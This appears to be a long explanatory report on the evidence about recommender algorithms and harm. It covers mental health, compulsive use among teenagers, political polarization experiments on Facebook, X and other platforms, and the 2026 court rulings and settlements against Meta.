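### Why bots and real viewers gave different pictures

A bot can show how a recommender responds to a pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. Suppose one user in 200 watches TikTok as Amnesty's accounts did and 44% of the videos each of them sees are potentially harmful, while nobody else sees any such videos. The average share across all users would be only 0.22%. A study of 1,181 people would include about six affected users, and researchers could easily conclude that there was no problem. On a platform with 100 million users, 500,000 would be affected.

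Bots also behave more consistently than people. Amnesty's accounts rewatched one kind of video and skipped everything else for hours, whereas a person might get bored, look for something funny or close the app. So a bot is likely to exaggerate how quickly a typical user's feed would narrow. But on YouTube, rule-following bots can miss much of what leads people to extremist videos, because they don't search, subscribe or follow links from other sites.

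Records of real viewing have the opposite weakness, because they mix the person's wishes with the recommender's influence. If someone subscribes to an extremist channel after seeing it recommended, their later visits look independent of the recommender. Counterfactual bots reduce this problem by starting from real histories, but those histories already reflect any earlier influence from the recommender.

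### Mental health and politics

The evidence on politics gives little support to the claim that YouTube's recommendations have led many people to extremism since 2019. It does not show what happened before then, or whether a small number of people are more susceptible. The findings may not apply to TikTok, where the system picks almost every video and the viewer decides only whether to keep watching.

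The case that recommenders narrow exposure is stronger for mental health. Studies using automated accounts, manually run accounts and the feeds of people with eating disorders all found that TikTok shows more distressing or diet-related videos to users who have shown interest in them or are at risk. This harm also requires less influence over the user than radicalization does, because a feed full of despairing videos could make a depressed teenager worse without changing their beliefs.

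Evidence that such feeds make people worse is thinner and comes largely from testimony and individual cases. Researchers can't ethically show hundreds of depressive videos to depressed teenagers to test this, but TikTok may already have data from an experiment that reduced exposure instead. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes, he was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes TikTok had designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with other users would show how much the changes reduced exposure and, with surveys or health data, whether they protected anyone.

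## Compulsive use and young people's mental health

Compulsive use is use that a person finds hard to stop and that harms or displeases them. Rabbit holes are harmful because of their content, but a feed that is hard to stop using can be harmful even if it shows only cooking videos.

Heavy use is defined only by the time a person spends, whereas compulsive use continues despite the person's resolve to stop. A retired person who happily watches four hours of gardening videos a day is a heavy user but not a compulsive one. Use is compulsive when, for example, a student spends 40 minutes on Instagram at two every morning after resolving not to. Clinical addiction is a medical diagnosis, and neither of the two main manuals of mental disorders, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, lists addiction to social media, although some psychiatrists use the term.

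An internal Meta presentation from August 2022 estimated that 18.3% of weekly teenage Instagram users behaved in ways that suggested problematic use, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). It also estimated that 7.4% used the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. The court says problematic use is confirmed by the fact that the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, though on its own this figure shows only heavy use.

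The distinction between compulsive use and total screen time seems to matter for health. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths*, followed 4,285 American children for four years from about the age of ten. Those who reported high or rising addictive use of social media were roughly twice as likely as the rest to report suicidal behaviour. Total screen time at the start did not predict it. But distress can also make it harder to put a phone down, so the study doesn't show which came first.

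Adults often use their phones more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 US adults and gave some of them a tool for limiting their own time on social media and similar apps. This group cut its use by 16% on average, even though setting limits was optional. Using a model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

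### What ranking adds to scrolling and notifications

Several features keep people using an app. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where someone might have stopped. Autoplay starts the next video without any input, and notifications bring people back after they leave. The ranking model determines what they see in the app.

It is hard to say how much each feature contributes, because the features can strengthen one another. The table gives invented figures for daily use of four versions of an app.

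| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed with an end | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Infinite scroll | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |

Replacing the ranked feed in the full version saves 25 minutes, and so does removing infinite scroll. Doing both saves only 35 minutes, so attributing 25 minutes to each feature would count 15 minutes twice.

To isolate the effect of ranking, a company has to change only the ranking for a random group of users. The 2020 experiment that moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed came close. It showed that ranking increases the time people spend on the platforms, but not whether they regretted the extra time. Facebook's 2018 survey found no difference in well-being, but it compared two versions of a ranked feed. Neither result provides much evidence about how ranking affects teenagers' mental health.

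The evidence on notifications also concerns time spent. A 2020 Meta presentation included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. Sock-puppet audits can't measure effects on users, such as lost sleep, because the accounts are artificial.

### Experiments that switch off accounts

The best causal evidence on mental health comes from experiments that pay people to leave a platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of US adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to people who stayed.

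A much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), covered about 35,000 adults before the 2020 election. Some deactivated either Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the others did so for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

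These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But the effect could be larger for a few people, because the average would be the same if one person in ten improved by 0.6 and nobody else changed.

A small average decline in mental health can also push many people over the cut-off for depression. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared US colleges that got access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve and 15% of students were above the cut-off before, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 17%, an increase of about 20,000 students per million.

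Facebook had no ranked feed during that expansion, because it didn't launch News Feed until September 2006. Much of the harm that Braghieri and colleagues found therefore can't have come from a recommender. They suggest that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. Deactivation studies can't isolate the recommender's effect either, because leaving Facebook removes ranking, notifications, news and messages from friends all at once.

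The experiments that paid people to leave social media have other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had left, and may have reported feeling better because they expected to. They were also all adults who had agreed to leave for money. A teenager who quits alone may miss plans that friends make online, which would not happen if the whole class quit, so these experiments could understate the benefit of a collective change.

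Ferguson (2024) is more sceptical. *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe social media is a major cause of teenage depression, objected that the analysis mixed breaks of a few days with breaks of several weeks. If leaving social media causes withdrawal at first, the results from short breaks could cancel out the benefit of long ones in the average.

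### Following teenagers over time

Most experiments leave out minors, so the evidence on teenagers comes more from longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When children's use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, with standardized effects of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years. Higher symptoms did not predict more use the following year.

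That order of events counts against the idea that depression leads children to use their phones more. Comparing children with themselves over time also removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as family background, but not of changes that affect both phone use and mood, such as a falling-out with friends.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the research for *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024). The committee concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

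Expert witnesses had the same disagreement in New Mexico. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most longitudinal studies found that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down become less lonely and less depressed. Three experts for Meta, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, replied that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms.

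Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, gave the most specific figures. He estimated that among 11- to 17-year-olds in New Mexico with a mental health concern, 21% would not have had it without social media. That is about one in ten of all children that age. These figures imply that nearly half of all children in this age group had a concern, so the category is broad. One of the specific harms he estimated was sleeping less than eight hours.

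A simple version of this kind of calculation is

attributable share = p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)]

where p is the share of children exposed and R is their risk relative to unexposed children. If 60% are exposed and their risk is 1.45 times as high, the attributable share is 21%. But R has to measure the effect of social media alone. If half of the extra risk came from something else, such as trouble at home, the attributable share would fall to 12%. Ward adjusted for the other causes that a 2023 state survey had recorded and drew on the wider literature, but no survey records them all.

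Together, the experiments and longitudinal studies suggest that a small average harm is more likely than no harm. They do not establish how large the harm is for the most vulnerable teenagers, and they provide little evidence about how much of the harm recommenders cause.

### The New Mexico judgment of August 2026

In one phase of New Mexico's two-phase case against Meta, a jury found in March 2026 that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the under-18s who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The 75,000 figure therefore does not measure how many teenagers became ill.

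Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. On 6 August he ruled for the state, finding that New Mexico had a youth mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause". He accepted Ward's analysis and considered the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. He had cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared responsibility.

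The judge found that infinite scroll, autoplay, like counts and notifications make the apps very hard for many adolescents to resist, and that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. The state's expert on algorithms, Arvind Narayanan, had suggested alternatives, such as asking users more often what they value and measuring that value over longer periods. Even so, Biedscheid granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms. He gave several reasons:

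- The state's requests were vague and aspirational, so nobody could measure whether Meta had complied.
- They would interfere too much with Meta's business. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and said that these requests would be like putting the factory into receivership.
- They would change how Meta displays other people's posts. That would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.
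- Meta's rivals use similar features but were not part of the case, so restricting Meta alone could damage it unfairly. The judge applied this reasoning to infinite scroll and autoplay as well, and said that industry-wide rules were a matter for legislators and regulators.

He was more willing to restrict features further removed from content. For users under 18, Meta must stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day.

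The order does bar Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to the child. An internal test in 2019 found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. A ban on one kind of recommendation is easier to check than an instruction to optimize for well-being.

If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period for complying with the order pauses. In a separate case, another New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta on 21 October 2026 to pay $25 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that this judgment was for misleading Facebook users about matters such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech.

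### What the Los Angeles verdict established

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, and found that the companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). It later added $3 million in punitive damages. The ABA Journal reported that jurors also found, by ten votes to two, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

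Section 230 would have blocked a claim about the videos K.G.M. watched, so her lawyers focused on the platforms' design. Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict in June. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence of harm from Meta's design features "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*).

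The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming one person. A civil jury only has to find this more likely than not. It didn't estimate how much of her depression and anxiety would have remained without the apps, or how many other users have had the same experience. The verdict also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the case concerned the apps' design as a whole.

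New Mexico's legal test similarly requires only that a cause be a significant link to the harm. It need not be the only explanation and can work with other causes. A court can therefore call Meta's platforms a significant cause even if their average effect on a teenager is small. Judges and juries also have to decide on the evidence in front of them and, unlike scientists, can't wait for a better study.

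The appeals may not resolve the scientific question either. Meta argues that the Los Angeles verdict circumvents Section 230 and the First Amendment. A win on those grounds would overturn the verdict without changing the evidence about K.G.M.'s health.

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. In the second Los Angeles test case, Meta settled during jury selection in late October 2026, leaving Snap, which makes Snapchat, as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

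### The settlement with the states

State attorneys general sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed features that drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion. The judge approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the case produced no finding on causation.

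The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no display of like counts
- the option of a feed that is not personalized

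About $5 billion of the settlement money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable terms (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. This condition partly addresses Biedscheid's worry about restricting one company while its rivals carry on as before.

Ranking remains the default, and the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. Few teenagers may use the optional feed, since users rarely change such settings. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, criticized the settlement for relying on parents instead of changing the default algorithms. An independent auditor will check compliance, but the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so outside researchers may not learn whether the limits improve health. Claims by individuals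 and school districts continue.

### Regulating the feed itself

The European Commission has gone further than the American courts. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender together. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok rejected the finding, which is separate from the November one on rabbit holes.

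California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds personalized from their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions, arguing that choosing what to show a teenager is a form of speech. The Supreme Court had held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's decisions about moderating content are protected expression, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too.

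On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the provisions. According to *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that banning self-harm content expresses a value judgement, whereas a personalized feed only reflects users' apparent interests. For example, a platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that someone will watch them, not because its managers value the content.

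Real feeds, however, reflect a company's judgements as well as a user's behaviour. A company that counts a reply ten times as much as a like, or pushes down clickbait, has judged what deserves attention. This helps the companies' case, because it looks more like editing than Davila's example suggests. But SB 976 would still let them make such judgements, as long as they did not tailor a child's feed to the child's past behaviour without a parent's consent.

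Treating a feed as the company's own speech can also weaken its defence under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so the law did not protect them.

Davila ruled only that the companies are unlikely to win and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. In September 2025, an appeals court had let most of SB 976 stand but blocked its rule on hiding like counts, treating the rule as a restriction on speech. Eleven months later, Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts on the grounds that they have little to do with content.

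## Effects on political attitudes and polarization

Recommenders can change the mix of political posts that people see, as audits of X and TikTok have found. Whether this changes anyone's politics is a separate question, and the answer depends on which of three outcomes researchers measure:

- Exposure is what people see, such as the share of posts in a feed that come from conservatives.
- Issue attitudes are what people think, such as whether they consider immigration more urgent than health care.
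- Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

Researchers usually measure warmth with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A Democrat who rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. A feed full of posts about crime could convince this person that crime is the country's biggest problem without changing either rating, while a feed full of insults could lower their rating of Republicans to 15 even if their policy opinions stayed the same.

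Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after every post. Posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking left users with a better opinion of their own side and a worse opinion of the other than posts from a chronological feed did. But a reaction seconds after reading may be gone by the next day. To look for lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for days or months and then survey them.

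### The Meta experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group a chronological feed for three months, which cut the time they spent on Facebook. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the change also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil content by almost half. Yet the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, polarization over issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. In another experiment, Meta removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw less political news but were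 no less polarized.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether echo chambers cause polarization. For a random group among 23,377 users, the researchers demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The share of what people saw that came from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the freed space went to politically neutral sources. The change had no significant effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, views of the candidates and belief in false claims.

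The change in political content was small, however. People in the control group saw about 143 items a day from like-minded sources, and people in the treatment group saw about 92. About 7% of what the median Facebook user sees is political. If the same share of these items was political, the experiment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day from each person's feed.

Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They note that adding like-minded content might increase polarization more than removing it reduces polarization, but for ethical reasons they chose not to test this. They also could not measure how years of Facebook use had already affected participants.

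### Did Meta's emergency changes affect the results?

Critics later objected that Meta had altered Facebook's ranking while the experiments were running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, who had compared Facebook's ranked feed with the chronological feed, had not reported these changes.

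Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, or about 59 posts for every 100 in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, still 22% lower than in the chronological feed. The real correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment.

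The implications for polarization are less clear. If Facebook's usual ranking is more inflammatory than the emergency version, comparing the emergency version with a chronological feed would understate the effect of ranking. This is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups had Facebook's ranked feed and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

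Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two members of the Meta project, strongly rejected the broader charge that academics had let industry partners control how they coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* countered that using a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

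According to Nyhan and colleagues, the academic researchers had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But they relied on an internal Facebook classifier to classify users as liberal or conservative. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

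### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of the Meta experiments took something away from people who had already used a ranked feed, perhaps for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, giving an algorithmic feed to people who had been using a chronological one. X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users, 76% of whom were using the algorithmic feed, and paid each person to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

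The table shows the results for the four groups, in percent.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
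| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning on the algorithm raised support for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. Each person's score moves in steps of one third, so the average rise is equivalent to one person in seven moving up a step. Across all the questions about policy and current events, opinion shifted right by 0.12 standard deviations.

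Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to any of the outcomes in the table. A small sample can't explain this, because the two groups that started with the algorithm had about 3,800 people, compared with about 1,200 in the two that started without it. The algorithm changed opinions on current issues, but switching it on or off didn't change people's party identification or affective polarization (how much they dislike the other side), and those estimates were very close to zero.

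Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also contained 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. These figures, like those from the earlier study of Twitter's control group, depend on using a chronological feed as the baseline.

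Opinions seem to have shifted mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, cautioned against reading political intent into the result. He said the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative in this setting.

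### Why switching it off changed so little

The accounts that people follow may explain much of the asymmetry. A ranked feed introduces users to new accounts, some of which they follow. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept following the same accounts as before.

Gauthier and colleagues examined what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts would have supplied about 24% of posts for people who had switched the algorithm on, compared with 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If those who had switched it on had then switched back, they would still have seen many more conservative posts than before. Long-term users of the algorithm would have been in a similar position when they switched it off.

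In the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up with views much like those of people who had used it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm had already shifted its long-term users. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than those long-term users. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

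New follows probably don't explain the whole effect. Switching the algorithm on increased the share of people who followed conservative accounts by 3.7 percentage points, but it increased the share with an unfavourable view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Some people may have changed their minds because of posts from accounts they didn't follow, and then kept their new opinions. A better test would switch the algorithm on for users with chronological feeds and, after several weeks, switch it off for a random half of them.

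The Meta experiments therefore can't rule out that Facebook's ranking had a political effect. Users had already chosen friends, pages and groups while using a ranked feed, and a chronological feed would still show them posts from those sources. We don't know whether the ranking did shift opinions, because nobody has tested switching Facebook's algorithm on, as the X experiment did. The X results may not apply to Facebook, which is less political and relies more on friends. The X and Meta experiments agree on affective polarization.

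### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, such as showing more news and less entertainment, and the effects of some of these changes could cancel out. To test whether hostile posts make people hostile, researchers need to change only those posts. However, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, notes that platforms rarely collaborate on experiments.

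*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as it loaded. The study, which *Science* published in 2025, covered 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

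The researchers left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving hostile posts far down the feed or adding more of them, with a separate control group for each change. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

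The first intervention removed about 91% of the exposure to hostile posts, while the second increased it by only 23%, with posts that matched the participant's politics. The smaller change had a similar effect, which fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding divisive content has a larger effect than removing it, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts, but political posts attracted more than non-political ones, so a ranking model could increase exposure to hostility just by promoting political posts.

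### Bridging-based ranking

Platforms can make a feed less divisive by demoting hostile posts or by using bridging-based ranking, which favours items that people on different sides of a divide both value. The table compares two posts, using invented numbers.

| | Democrats who value it | Republicans who value it | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 40% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
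| Post B | 18% | 16% | 17% | 16% |

If the two parties are equally large, a system that ranks posts by overall approval puts post A first. A simple bridging system ranks each post by its approval in the party that likes it less, so it puts post B first. Post B doesn't have to be centrist or even political, and could be a flood warning or a good joke.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested bridging alongside other approaches. Three of its five rankings came from a competition among researchers, and a browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The study included 9,386 Americans and ran for about six months around the 2024 election. The table gives each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

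| Ranking | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
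| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, with an average of −0.027. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

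Only the Diverse Approval ranking scored posts by whether both parties would value them, and it used a language model's predictions instead of real reactions. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names scored posts by their wording. A kindly worded post can still appeal to only one party, so the experiment is better evidence for promoting civil language and news than for bridging in the strict sense of promoting posts that both parties value.

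Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a less divisive feed does not have to conflict with a company's business, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest negative effect on user experience (−0.068), and it didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Taken together, the rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, but trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

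### How much the small effects mean

A reduction of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of change, based on the long-term rise in American affective polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar comparison for their result. These comparisons make the effects sound larger than they are, because the yearly rise is small on a 100-point scale. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that other methods reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average. But most of those methods are single sessions, whereas a platform can permanently change its ranking for everyone.

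The result could also be due to chance. Stray and colleagues planned to test ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold for significance. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

An effect this small would be consistent with the bounds that Nyhan and colleagues reported, but they calculate that their sample could have detected a change in affective polarization of just 0.019 standard deviations. A better explanation for the different results may be that Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts based on who shared them, while Piccardi and colleagues demoted posts for their hostility.

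Results from one country or platform may not apply elsewhere. When researchers paid Americans to leave Facebook in 2018, political polarization fell. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a French experiment in which leaving Facebook had almost no effect on how people felt about opposing parties or immigrants. The experiments on rankings were all in the US, and all but the 2023 one took place in an election year.

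### Phones and dropouts

Browser extensions work on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues recruited only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, and could not change what they saw on their phones. If someone spends half their time on each device and the effect is proportional to exposure, the experiment would measure only half the effect of changing the feed on both. People who use social media on computers may also react differently from people who don't. The experiment that switched X's feeds avoids much of this problem because participants could follow their assignment on any device, but in most cases the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports that they did so.

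Dropouts are another weakness. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair. But the results come from people willing to keep a research extension for months. If the people most irritated by a new feed left early in every group, the experiment would understate how much users would dislike it.

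A larger share of participants finished the shorter experiments. Of the people who completed the first survey, 82% finished the seven-week study of X's feeds, and 76% of the qualified participants finished the ten-day study of hostile posts. The ten-day study also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, roughly one in four, and two-thirds of its participants were Democrats.

### When everyone's feed changes

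All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with millions of users. The participants' friends, and the politicians and journalists the participants follow, still have the old ranking and continue to post whatever it promotes.

If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, creators would have a reason to change what they make, as BuzzFeed's chief executive warned after Facebook's 2018 update. Comparing one user with another can't reveal the effect of creators' changes, because they reach every feed. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the Meta experiments. A platform's ranking could make the whole country's politics more hostile even if people with a chronological feed were as polarized as everyone else.

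Ordinary users influence one another by sharing posts, which makes an experiment's treatment and control groups more alike, as in the study of Twitter's control group. The news-ranking experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues captures how readers influence one another through a ranking, but it measured clicks rather than attitudes.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment suggests, because people who see less hostility may share less of it, and creators may become more constructive if that wins them an audience. But creators could also learn to game the new ranking, for example by phrasing partisan attacks in the compassionate language that a classifier rewards. A platform could test for these indirect effects by changing the ranking for entire regions and comparing them with others, but it would need many regions to separate the effect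 of the ranking from other influences on their politics.

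## Auditing a recommender from outside the company

Only a platform can change its ranking for whole regions and compare the results. Academics, journalists and campaign groups have to rely on what the platform displays, what its users are willing to share and what the company publishes. An audit is a structured test of a system for a specific harm or breach of the rules, and deciding exactly what to test can be the hardest part.

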